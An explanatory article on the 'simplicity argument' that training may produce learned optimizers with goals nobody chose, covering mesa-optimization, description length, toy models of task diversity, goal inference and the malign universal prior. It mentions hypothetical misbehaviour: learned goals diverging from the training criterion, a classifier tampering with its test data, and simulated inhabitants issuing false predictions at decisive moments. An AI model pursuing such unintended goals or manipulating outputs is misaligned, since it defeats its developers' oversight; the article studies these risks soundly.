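# The simplicity argument for learned agents: program length, neural network training and the evidence

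## The argument that agents are the simple solution

In AI safety research, the simplicity argument for learned agents concerns how a machine learning system could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Writing down the right response to every situation takes a great deal of space, while a goal and a procedure for working out how to reach it may take little. If training tends to produce compact solutions, then on a hard enough task it may produce the goal and the procedure. This matters to safety researchers because developers choose the criterion they train a model on but don't directly choose the goal it ends up with. That goal can agree with the criterion on all the training data and still differ from it in later situations.

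### Training as a search over programs

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in an image, a board position or a stretch of text as a row of numbers, multiplies and combines these layer by layer, and produces an answer. Changing the weights changes what the formula computes. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a companion to a blog essay, explains this with a simple case, fitting a line to data. The line has two parameters, a and b, and each choice of values, such as a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, is one candidate model. A large language model has billions of parameters.

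Engineers compare candidates using a loss, a number that is lower when the outputs are better. For a straight line, a formula gives the best parameters. Large networks have no such formula, so engineers use gradient descent. This algorithm works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process many times.

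On the program-search view, each setting of a network's weights is a program, and training searches through these programs. *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?*, a write-up of a class project, describes this in terms of program synthesis, the field that builds programs automatically from a specification. In these terms, the network is a sketch with holes in it, the weights fill the holes, and low loss is the specification.

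Zach Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, defends a more ambitious version. Any network is trivially a program, since a computer can run it, but Furman claims that training finds a further program inside that one, much as an engineer configures a generic grid of logic components into a particular circuit. He uses "program" here to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which reads only a few inputs. Without that limit, a single piece could be a lookup table for the whole problem. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs and still be different programs. For example, one may look up sums in a memorized table while the other calculates them.

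Furman calls all this a hypothesis. He writes that networks can learn structured solutions, but the evidence does not show that they always do, or that there is a consistent bias toward simplicity. He also points out that, because weights vary smoothly and programs do not, the theory does not yet specify where in the space of weights one program ends and the next begins. He is less confident about reinforcement learning (training by reward for actions) than about training on labelled data or text. This is a difficulty for the argument about agents, because the idea of learned agents fits reinforcement learning best.

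### Description length

A council could tell households when to put their bins out over the next ten years by printing a list of about 260 dates or by writing "every second Tuesday from 6 January". Both give the same information, but the rule is much shorter. Ten years of lottery results follow no such rule, so their shortest description is about as long as the full list.

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a behaviour is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces it. This length depends on the language chosen, just as the rule for the bins is short only for a reader who already knows what a Tuesday is.

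*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard statistical argument for preferring short descriptions. At most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. With so few short candidates, a wrong one is unlikely to match every example by luck. Choosing the shortest predictor that fits the data, the rule of minimum description length, is therefore a sensible way to learn. Whether gradient descent does anything like this is a separate question, and much of the dispute over learned agents depends on it.

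### The premises

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. With that term the argument runs as follows.

1. On some tasks, good performance needs a complex policy: the right action varies over a huge number of situations.
2. Among the programs that perform well, training tends to settle on compact ones.
3. A goal plus a search procedure is a compact program for such a policy.
4. So training on such a task may produce a model that contains a goal and a search procedure, whether or not anyone intended it.

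"Complex" in the opening premise has to mean long when written out case by case, and a policy can be complex in this sense even if a short program produces it. The word cannot mean a long description length in the strict sense, because the argument later relies on the policy having a short program.

It is easy to show that a search is shorter than a complete table of answers, but hardly anybody expects a trained network to contain a complete table. The serious rival is a set of heuristics, which map features of a situation directly to a response without comparing options. A good set may perform nearly as well as a search at a moderate length. To argue that training probably will produce an agent, and not only that it may, a defender has to show that a goal plus search also beats heuristics once the program's length includes the knowledge of the world that the search needs to predict what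 its candidate actions would do. The defender also has to use "compact" in the same sense throughout. If training favors programs that are compact by some other measure, the shortness of a search procedure in an ordinary programming language is little evidence that training will produce one.

### The formulation of 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the argument its usual modern form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, policies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A route planner is an optimizer, and so is gradient descent, which searches over weights and scores them by the loss. When gradient descent produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a learned optimizer,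 which they call a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta" and means one level below). The learned optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent hidden somewhere inside.

They use a bottle cap as an example of something the definition excludes. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. A person searched through possible designs and picked one that held water, so the cap is a product of optimization but not an optimizer itself. They put most image classifiers in the same category, because training has reduced their error but the finished network does not in general search for anything.

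Training on tic-tac-toe would not push a network toward becoming an optimizer, because a few simple rules give perfect play and the network has only to learn those. Chess and Go have so many positions, and branch so widely, that calculating afresh in each position works better than following rules prepared in advance. The strongest programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The researchers think it plausible that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search internally. The hand-written programs are suggestive but limited evidence for this, because they show that search helps at chess without showing that gradient descent would find a search unaided.

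They also argue that a learned optimizer is a compressed version of whatever policy it carries out, because the weights need to encode only how to search for good actions, not the actions themselves. In their example of a single long maze, a list of every turn has a high description length, while a general method for solving mazes has a fairly low one. Strong enough selection for short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on just one. By contrast, a general method would not help a classifier trained on random noise, because the noise, like the lottery results, has no pattern to exploit.

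The paper makes a more cautious claim than its reputation suggests. It says that a search for the shortest source code that solves a task could plausibly arrive at an optimizer, but that this is "less clear" for realistic training methods. It predicts some simplicity bias in almost any training process, and attributes this to explicit penalties on the weights, the architecture, and the model's limited size, which forces it to use its capacity efficiently. It offers theoretical considerations and no demonstrations, explaining that learned optimizers would mostly appear in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and that nobody at the time could inspect a network well enough to check.

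Later restatements vary in how much of this caution they keep. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, treats it as known that gradient descent on diverse tasks favours compact algorithms with an internal search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, is closer to the original. It says that when a model must handle a wide variety of inputs, searching for a good answer "can be advantageous" compared with memorizing one for each situation, and it applies this both to models that predict the next word and to those trained by reward.

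### Three claims that share the word "agent"

An agent here is a system that chooses its actions based on their expected effect on a goal. People who call a model an agent may mean that it behaves as if it had a goal, that it runs an internal search, or that it stores an explicit objective. A model can fit some of these descriptions without the others, and each requires different evidence.

**Behaving as if it had a goal.** The evidence for this is what the model does, especially in new situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed toward an objective to the extent that assuming it is optimizing that objective predicts its actions well. A mouse that heads for the cheese from wherever it starts scores higher than one that wanders at random.

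Such a test can be too easy to pass. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Rajcic and Søgaard add a case in which a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as optimal movement. They also ask how a test could distinguish wanting this piece of cheese from wanting any cheese, or from wanting to stop being hungry, and conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. This conclusion is stronger than their examples support. Several of them show only that observers can't tell two goals apart in an environment where both call for the same actions.

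An internal search generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and returns a good one. Performance on the training tasks cannot show that a model does this, because training might have selected a set of heuristics that produces the same actions. OpenAI Five, for example, played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level and plainly acted as if it wanted to win. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Evan Hubinger guessed that the system did little internal search and was mostly "a grab bag of heuristics".

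Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why anyone would define optimizers by their internals when gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger replied that models that behave alike on the training data may behave differently on new data, and that which of them training produces depends on its biases, such as a bias toward simplicity. To ask whether those biases favour optimizers, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple that is. This seems right, and it means that the simplicity argument is primarily a claim about internal structure. Because the argument concerns the length of the program itself, observing goal-like behaviour does not confirm that the behaviour comes from a short search.

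The evidence must therefore come from inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, uses probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to decode the map of a grid world that a language model appears to hold. It then checks whether the model's moves make sense given that map, and looks for plans as well. A model with a faulty map may miss its target even though its moves make sense given the map, and a purely behavioural score would count this as failure. However, finding a plan would not show that the model had searched for it. Researchers would also need signs that the model considered alternatives and rejected them.

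**Storing an explicit objective** means that some part of the model represents what it is aiming at and that the model scores its options against it. Filan asked Hubinger about a maze program written by a bad programmer, in which a variable called "my_utility" stands for the longest path and another called "my_maximizer" in fact minimizes. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its objective is the opposite of what the variable name suggests. To tell whether something in a network that resembles a goal is in fact its objective, we therefore need to know how the rest of the network uses it and whether altering it directs the behaviour toward a different end.

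It is not always clear in practice what counts as an optimizer. Hubinger hesitantly agreed that a thermostat behaves as if it had an objective without having one internally, although one could reply that its dial stores a target temperature and that it lacks only the search. Filan pointed out that he spends much of his day on autopilot, but Hubinger still counted humans as learned optimizers produced by evolution, because they search at least some of the time and may use those searches to revise their habits. He did not consider them a central example.

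### The convergent rationality thesis

The simplicity argument also supports a broader idea, which David Krueger (2019) named the convergent rationality thesis in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. The thesis is that as AI systems grow more capable, they tend to become more rational, in the sense of choosing actions for their consequences, even if they did not start out that way. Krueger illustrates it with a classifier trained for accuracy, which could in principle score 100% by tampering with the test data until it contained only one class. In his experience, ordinary classifiers do not do this even when they have the opportunity. A strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start to do so with enough capacity and enough pressure to perform.

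Krueger suspected that this strong version is wrong. Much of what people call rationality looked to him like a design choice, since engineers can build systems that ignore the future or reason from a fixed and faulty model of the world. He was also dissatisfied with older arguments for the thesis, such as Steve Omohundro's from 2008, because they seemed to him to assume a system that is already fairly rational. He thought the simplicity argument, which doesn't need that assumption, was broadly correct. According to this argument, once a task is complex enough, the simplest solution is to set up a more agent-like process and hand the problem to it, and this solution is "therefor the easiest for weakly guided search", such as gradient descent. That inference is a substantial assumption, because a solution can be short to write down but hard for gradient descent to reach.

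Rohin Shah, summarizing the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, stated its thesis as the claim that AI systems must become more rational or agent-like as they become more capable, and named the simplicity of agent-like solutions as its strongest support. Krueger found "must" too strong and preferred to say that unbounded growth in capability drives unbounded growth in rationality. Shah thought the thesis was probably true, largely because people have goals and will build goal-directed systems to serve them. Krueger considered such deliberate design the larger source of risk but wanted to keep it separate from the thesis, which concerns systems that become agents without anyone deciding that they should. Without deliberate design as a reason, the thesis has to depend mostly on the simplicity argument.

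### The main objections

A search saves program length by computing at the moment of use, so any pressure to run quickly favours heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and it may be unable to find a search procedure if half of one is useless. The solution that gradient descent learns most easily is also not necessarily the shortest to describe, and *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) bases its own measure of difficulty on this distinction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses that description length varies with the choice of language. Since every predictor favours what is simple by some measure, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats the discovery of a simplicity bias in networks as only the start of an explanation. Trained networks may turn out, on inspection, to be large collections of heuristics.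 Even where a goal and a search do emerge, their compactness does not determine which goal it is, especially in a model trained to imitate people who have many goals.

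## When a goal plus a search is shorter than the full answer

The simplicity argument needs a goal plus a search procedure to be a short program for a complicated policy. An inequality puts a ceiling on how long that program is. Take an objective, a model of the environment and a search procedure, and suppose that the search, when it runs on the other two, picks exactly the actions of some policy. Writing K for description length,

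K(policy) ≤ K(objective) + K(environment model) + K(search procedure) + c.

We can prove this by joining the three programs end to end and adding a few instructions, whose length is the constant c, that pass the objective and the model to the search. The result is a program for the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can't be longer. The saving arises because a list of actions grows with every situation the policy covers, while the right-hand side stays the same.

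### What each term costs

The objective is a rule that scores outcomes. "Be at the exit" and "checkmate the other king" each take few bits, but an objective can also be long. For example, a rule that gives full marks for following a particular list of a million actions is as long as the list.

The search procedure is usually short, and the same one works in many environments. For example, a program can try every one-step route, then every two-step route, and so on until one reaches the target. This works in a maze, on a road network and in a sliding-block puzzle.

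The environment model predicts what each candidate action would do. For chess, it consists of the rules of the game, which fit on a page. For driving, it has to cover how cars, cyclists and wet roads behave, and is probably much longer than the other two terms together.

Sometimes the input supplies most of the model that a search needs. A program that receives a drawing of a maze doesn't need to store the walls, only the rule that it can't pass through them. A chess position shows where the pieces stand but not how a knight moves, so a chess program still has to store the rules. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a learned optimizer can be much simpler if it can work out the important features of its environment while it runs, because training then has less to build in.

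Even a policy made of heuristics may have to encode a model of its environment when the input does not supply one. *General agents contain world models*, a 2025 paper by Jonathan Richens and co-authors, proves this for certain policies that take a goal as input and act in an environment with finitely many, fully visible states. If such a policy does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large family, including goals with many steps, an observer can use its choices to estimate the probabilities of where each action leads. The observer offers the policy a choice between two goals, such as reaching a certain state at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the policy switches its choice indicates how likely the action is to lead to that state. The estimate improves as the goals get longer and the policy fails less often. There is no such guarantee for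 a policy that is good only at one-step goals.

Since the recovery procedure is itself a short program, a policy made of heuristics that serve a wide range of goals can't be much shorter than the approximate model it yields. This only partly supports the simplicity argument. The theorem doesn't cover a network that learns a single goal, such as winning at chess, and such a network can leave out whatever is irrelevant to that goal. And even when an observer can extract a model from a policy, the policy may not use that model to compare plans.

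### Counting bits in a maze

Suppose the route through a maze passes 400 junctions, each a choice between left and right. If the turns follow no pattern, a program that stores them needs 400 bits. Suppose a general path-finder, which works out the route from a drawing of any maze, needs 600 bits. That is 75 characters of text, which is very short but might be enough in a terse programming language. The figures of 400 and 600 bits are only illustrations.

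| Task | Stored turns | General path-finder |
|---|---|---|
| One maze with 400 turns | 400 bits | 600 bits |
| Two mazes with 400 turns each | 800 bits | 600 bits |
| One maze with 1,000 turns | 1,000 bits | 600 bits |

The stored list is shorter for a single maze of 400 turns, but the path-finder is shorter for two or more, and the difference grows by 400 bits with each additional maze. The path-finder is also shorter for a single maze of 1,000 turns, so variety isn't strictly necessary. Hubinger and colleagues' example likewise uses a single long maze.

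If the program does not receive a drawing of the maze, it has to store a map, which is usually longer than the route because it also records the dead ends. If the map takes 2,000 bits, the map and path-finder together take 2,600, compared with 400 for the route alone. Search then gives a shorter program only if the program has to find its way between many different places in the same maze. If each stored route takes 400 bits and the destination is given as input, search is shorter from the seventh route on.

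A stored list is also the easiest alternative for a path-finder to beat. Anyone who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually get out of a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall. This heuristic probably takes fewer bits than the path-finder and works on any number of such mazes, but it wanders into dead ends. It may well be the simplest good program if training rewards only reaching the exit, but it fails if training rewards taking the shortest route, and the path-finder then regains its advantage. The case for search therefore depends on both the number of mazes and how well the program has to perform.

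### The model of task diversity

Hubinger and colleagues give a separate argument for search that doesn't rely on short programs. It concerns where the work of selecting good actions takes place. They call this work optimization power and measure it in bits of selection, which are different from bits of program length. Each bit of selection halves the number of remaining candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one.

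Let P be the total optimization power that training applies, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let N be the number of different instances in the environment, for example N mazes. The trained model may do some selecting of its own each time it runs, and x is the number of bits it contributes to an instance in this way. Producing a model that can do this uses up f(x) bits of the training budget. Training spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning the policy directly, and it has to divide them among the N instances. The model's own search doesn't have to be divided, since all of it goes into whichever instance is at hand. Each instance therefore receives

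(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest, subject to P − f(x) not falling below zero.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. As an example, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. As x increases, the sum changes at a rate of 1 − 2x/N, so the best x is N/2 if the budget allows it. The budget limits x to 100, because 100² is 10,000.

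| Instances N | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search improves the total by a quarter of one percent, which is small enough to ignore in training. With a thousand, it is best to put the entire budget into building a searcher, which gives each instance ten times what direct tuning would. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. Plants carry out policies that evolution tuned directly, and those policies have to be simple because the tuning is spread over so many circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can work some things out as situations arise. The model also suggests training many separate systems on narrow tasks as a precaution, to keep N small for each.

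The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, because it rules out heuristics that work across instances. Suppose the 1,000 mazes fall into ten families, and one set of rules solves every maze in a family. Training then has only ten policies to tune, and the best x drops from 100 to 5. The paper concedes in a footnote that N is vague, since one can divide the same environment into instances at several levels. A more serious problem is that the model assumes good rules of thumb don't carry over from one instance to another, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

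The shape of f also matters. With f(x) = x², a small amount of search takes very few bits, so some search always helps. But a search procedure may need most of its parts before it does anything useful. Suppose any search at all takes 5,000 bits up front, so that f(x) = 5,000 + x². With 100 instances, the best searcher then gives each instance 75 bits and direct tuning gives 100, so search is worse in a case where it was better before. With 1,000 instances, search is still much better, at about 71 bits against 10. Variety therefore favours search in this model, but how much variety is needed depends on how many bits search takes up front, which nobody has measured.

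Hubinger and colleagues also assume that f doesn't depend on N, because they see search as a general method that looks much the same in any environment. That seems fair for the search procedure but less convincing for the environment model, which may have to grow as the instances become more varied. Experiments that vary the number of training tasks can test the prediction directly.

### An upper bound is not an identification

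The inequality sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for a policy, but doesn't determine what that program looks like. A thermostat could predict the temperature after "heat" and after "don't heat", then pick the better one. That program is short, but the rule "if it is colder than the dial, heat" is shorter and does the same thing. To conclude that the shortest program is an agent, meaning that it contains an internal search, one would have to show that every search-free program for the same policy is longer. No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program in general, so for realistic tasks such claims rest on judgement.

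The shortest program for one policy may also differ from the program that training finds, because training selects for low loss and many different policies usually achieve it. A set of heuristics that behaves slightly differently from the search may do just as well on the training data and take fewer bits. The inequality doesn't apply to these heuristics, because they implement a different policy.

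Short programs with complicated behaviour are also common, and most of them have nothing to do with goals. A pseudo-random number generator is a few lines of code whose output looks patternless. If it chose a robot's movements, a full table of those movements would be enormous and the program generating them tiny, but the robot would have no goal. A preference for short programs therefore does not by itself favour agents over generators. The demand for good performance rules out the generator, since random actions rarely do well at a hard task. The argument depends on combining the preference for short programs with the demand for good performance, and on there being tasks where only search satisfies both.

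### Lengths depend on the language

The figure of 600 bits for a path-finder depends on the programming language. The path-finder might take 10 bits in a language with a built-in command for finding paths, which would make search shorter than storing the turns from the first maze. In a language where loops take a lot of code, it might take 5,000 bits, and search would become shorter only at the thirteenth maze.

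The invariance theorem, a standard result, limits how much this can matter. For any two general-purpose languages, the length of the shortest description of anything differs by at most a fixed constant, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with a version of the language Python in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs a piece of quoted text as code, and quoted text is exempt from the rule. So the shortest way to write nearly any program is to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks, which adds only the length of the exec command.

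As the number of mazes grows, a fixed constant matters less, and the search program eventually becomes shorter in every language. For any particular training task, however, the constant can be arbitrarily large and may determine which program is shorter.

The choice of language can also matter by more than a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares predicting with acting when both use Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives each program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. A predictor combines the forecasts of all programs that agree with the data so far, weighted by this prior. Its number of errors on a computable sequence is bounded by a multiple of the sequence's description length, so changing the language changes the bound only by a constant.

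AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, uses the same prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable protection. In one of their constructions, the agent lives for m steps, and the language scrambles its actions with an m-bit key before they reach the environment. All keys have equal weight, so averaged over them, the expected reward is the same whatever the agent does, and every policy counts as optimal. In another, the prior puts a high probability on permanent zero reward after any departure from a chosen policy. AIXI then follows that policy as long as its expected reward for doing so does not fall too close to zero. It never tests its belief about other actions, because an agent learns only about the actions it takes, whereas a predictor finds out at each step whether it was right.

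Leike and Hutter admit that the scrambling language is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Their results also bear on the simplicity argument only indirectly, because they concern what an agent believes and not the length of the agent's own program. Still, they show that "it only changes things by a constant" is a theorem about compression and prediction, which shouldn't be applied to goal-directed behaviour without checking. For neural networks, the relevant language is the one that the architecture and training method in effect impose, and it may be very different from Python.

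### Many goals fit one policy

Even if a short program produces the behaviour, we cannot find its goal by looking for the shortest combination of objective and search that would explain the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They study how to infer what people want from what they do. They split a person's policy into a reward function, which scores actions in each state, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all of the person's rationality and irrationality. They treat the environment as known. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if applying the planner to the reward function gives the observed behaviour.

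Three absurd pairs of planner and reward function are always compatible with the policy. In the first, the planner ignores the reward function and outputs the policy, and the reward is zero for everything. In the second, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else. The bottle cap whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap is an example of this pair. In the third, the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else.

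The proof that the absurd pairs are short has two steps. First, applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy and takes only a few instructions, so no compatible pair can be shorter than the policy by more than a small constant. Second, each absurd pair can be built from the policy with a few more instructions, so it is longer than the policy by no more than a small constant. The absurd pairs are therefore among the shortest compatible pairs. By similar reasoning, if a sensible pair fits the behaviour, so does the pair with the opposite goals and a planner that gets everything backwards, which is only two minus signs longer. These results assume a reasonable language. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that one could design a language that abbreviates the right answer to a single digit, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

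They also argue that for humans the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and it doesn't apply to a program that is a clean search for a simple goal. That program's policy has a short description because the search generates it. The true pair is therefore close to the minimum length, as the absurd pairs are.

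A short policy is not evidence that a learned agent has a goal, because every policy can be described either as a planner with a reward or without any goal, at nearly the same length. These lengths match only up to a constant, which can hide a large difference in probability between an agent and its rivals. Under the universal prior, a difference of 20 bits changes the probability by a factor of about a million. But training produces one particular program without having to infer a goal from behaviour, and researchers can inspect that program to see how it works.

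### Comparing agents with devices

Comparing description lengths can still be informative if only certain kinds of description are allowed. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a test in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if an observer describes it directly by its response to each input, and an agent if the observer describes it by its goal and works out its actions from that.

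They start from three examples by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who describes a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's tree search. Describing it as a device takes a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

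The test assigns a prior probability of one half to the system being a device and one half to its being an agent. For each kind, it averages the probability of the observed actions over all the available descriptions. The probability that the system is an agent is then the agent average divided by the sum of the two averages. A description that makes an observation more probable also encodes it in fewer bits, so this is equivalent to comparing how well the two kinds of description compress the behaviour.

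Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 contexts and about 10^14 possible rule tables. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose it makes ten moves in a straight line through empty cells toward the red balloon, and each is the only best move. By their formulas, this sequence has a probability of at least 1/44 under the agent descriptions and 1/286 under the device descriptions, which makes the probability that the triangle is an agent 87% or slightly more. If it instead circles an open room along the walls, half of its moves lead away from any given balloon. Those moves all count as mistakes under the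 agent description, while the device description needs only a rule for turning at corners.

In their experiments, some trajectories were classified as agents and others as devices. A triangle that changed its target partway through still counted as an agent, as long as it rarely did so.

Picking a balloon takes two bits and specifying a full rule table takes 48, but this difference doesn't establish the saving that the simplicity argument predicts, because the test counts only the agent's objective. It leaves out the map and the calculation of the best route, which are two of the three main terms in the inequality. Orseau and colleagues consider what happens when these are counted. If the devices include all computable programs, weighted by the universal prior, one of those programs is an interpreter that runs any agent description. A device description is then never longer than the agent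 description by more than the interpreter's length, and further observation can't increase the agent description's advantage beyond that limit. They suggest a prior that also penalizes running time, which weakens the limit. But the agents' planning still goes uncounted, so almost anything may look like an agent. To counter this, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal.

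The result therefore depends on who or what has to run the search. It also concerns only behaviour. The AlphaGo network without its tree search gets a strong agent reading because its moves are good, but that reading doesn't show whether anything in the network compares alternatives.

### Agents inside simulated worlds

A preference for short programs can also lead to agents in a stranger way. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some short programs under the universal prior simulate entire worlds, and that the inhabitants of those worlds may try to influence the predictions. Such a program consists of some laws of physics, a starting state and a rule for reading off an output. It has no goal of its own and runs no search, and any agents evolve inside the simulation.

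Xu's restatement starts by using the universal prior to predict what a certain person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the person. The second may well be shorter, because the universe's beginning was probably simpler than a room with a human in it, and the universal prior does not depend on running time. But locating one person's typing in a universe takes many bits. A third program simulates a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what they broadcast. As with the exec command, going through another system makes the whole program shorter.

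The inhabitants would have a reason to broadcast predictions of our observations. If they work out that their physics is simple, they know that programs that simulate their world have a high prior weight. Accurate predictions keep that weight, and when an important decision comes up, they can send a false prediction that serves their own ends. Xu estimates that such a world could take as little as 16 bytes, including about 4 for the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads the output. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, compared with at least a million for the data that the predictor has to explain. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess. They are enough to specify any of the 2^64 patterns on an eight-by-eight grid, but nobody knows whether any of those patterns would lead to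 intelligent life.

Some obvious objections are weaker than they look. A program that predicts well and later turns treacherous seems to need extra bits for the treachery, but Xu replies that the treachery follows from what the inhabitants decide to do. Simulating other universes would also take them a lot of computing power. They could use the same computation for many targets, although Xu grants that they might still prefer to use their computing power for something else. They would also appear late in their world's history, possibly too late to control the simplest outputs. Christiano answers that a program that simulates our own universe also has to specify when to start reading, so both programs need those extra bits.

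Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute the comparison of lengths. The inhabitants can't know which observations the predictor has seen, so they have to pick a target at random from the worlds where influence is both valuable and possible, and happen to choose ours. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a program that draws from the same distribution of worlds without any inhabitants. It matches the data equally well and leaves out the physics, the evolution and the scheme. Finding the right location within the chosen world takes the same number of bits in both cases. Intelligence alone also wouldn't lead the inhabitants to attempt the scheme, since they would have to be willing to spend the resources it requires and never learn whether it worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if this story were the simplest explanation of a stream of data, we ought to believe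 it about our own lives.

This reply is strong if "worlds where influence is valuable and possible" has a short direct description. The phrase is brief in English, but a program would have to define value, influence and decisions from scratch. Christiano's side can answer that simulating a simple world with inhabitants may take less code than writing such a definition, because the inhabitants work it out while the program runs, and running time doesn't count toward program length. In that case, the shortest program that samples from the distribution may be one that simulates beings who sample from it. Cohen and Hutter think this very unlikely. Neither side has written the programs, and the disagreement depends on constants that nobody can currently estimate.

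abramdemski, in *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten posts on this dispute, and in one of them Cole Wyeth explains why he partly changed his mind. He had thought that the universal prior simply reasons correctly. If it gives some probability to our being in a simulation, then so should we, and there is no attack to worry about. What moved him was that the universal prior has no built-in expectation that the predictor is a computer somewhere in the world. It treats data from a camera on a robot as no more likely in advance than data from the inside of a star, and so it needs many bits to point to the camera. Beings who target only decision-makers rule out the stars from the start, which gives their hypothesis an advantage that a reasoner who knew it was a machine would not grant.

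Wyeth now thinks the argument is not obviously flawed, but he still doubts that it succeeds. The other world has to meet a long list of conditions, and its hypothesis loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. He guesses that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice. Nobody can run it in any case, and a neural network has far too little time per answer to run a program that must simulate the history of a civilization before its first useful output.

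## What changes when running time is limited

A program that plays perfect chess fits on a page. It follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, works backwards from the results, and picks a move that leads to the best outcome it can force. Judged by description length, which doesn't count running time, this is an excellent chess program, but it is far too slow to use. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need over 300 trillion years to look at each one once.

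In his 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the machine learning researcher Ivan Vendrov gives the even starker example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. He thinks it is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes more than 10^18 shuffles on average to sort a list of 20 items. Vendrov suspects that description length feels natural to programmers because their time is worth more than the computer's, so they write short programs and accept slow ones. A trained network can't be this slow, because its computation for each answer is limited.

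### Three ways to count time

Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Hutter's short guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the measure as

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log time(p) },

where the minimum is over all programs p that output x. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program.

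Levin's measure uses the logarithm of the running time so that it reflects how long it takes to find a program and run it once. If we search for an unknown program by running all programs side by side, we can give each program of l bits a share 2^−l of the computing time. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps then gets one step in every 1,024, so it finishes after about a million steps in total. The logarithm of a million is about 20, which is also the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), Levin states that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor. Hutter notes in his guide that this factor makes the method impractical. For a 600-bit program, it would be 2^600, or about 10^180.

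Another way to measure running time is by the size of a boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of gates that each apply an operation such as AND, OR or NOT to one or two bits. A program can state an instruction once and repeat it a million times, but a circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for every repetition. Its size therefore reflects both the information it stores and the amount of computation it does.

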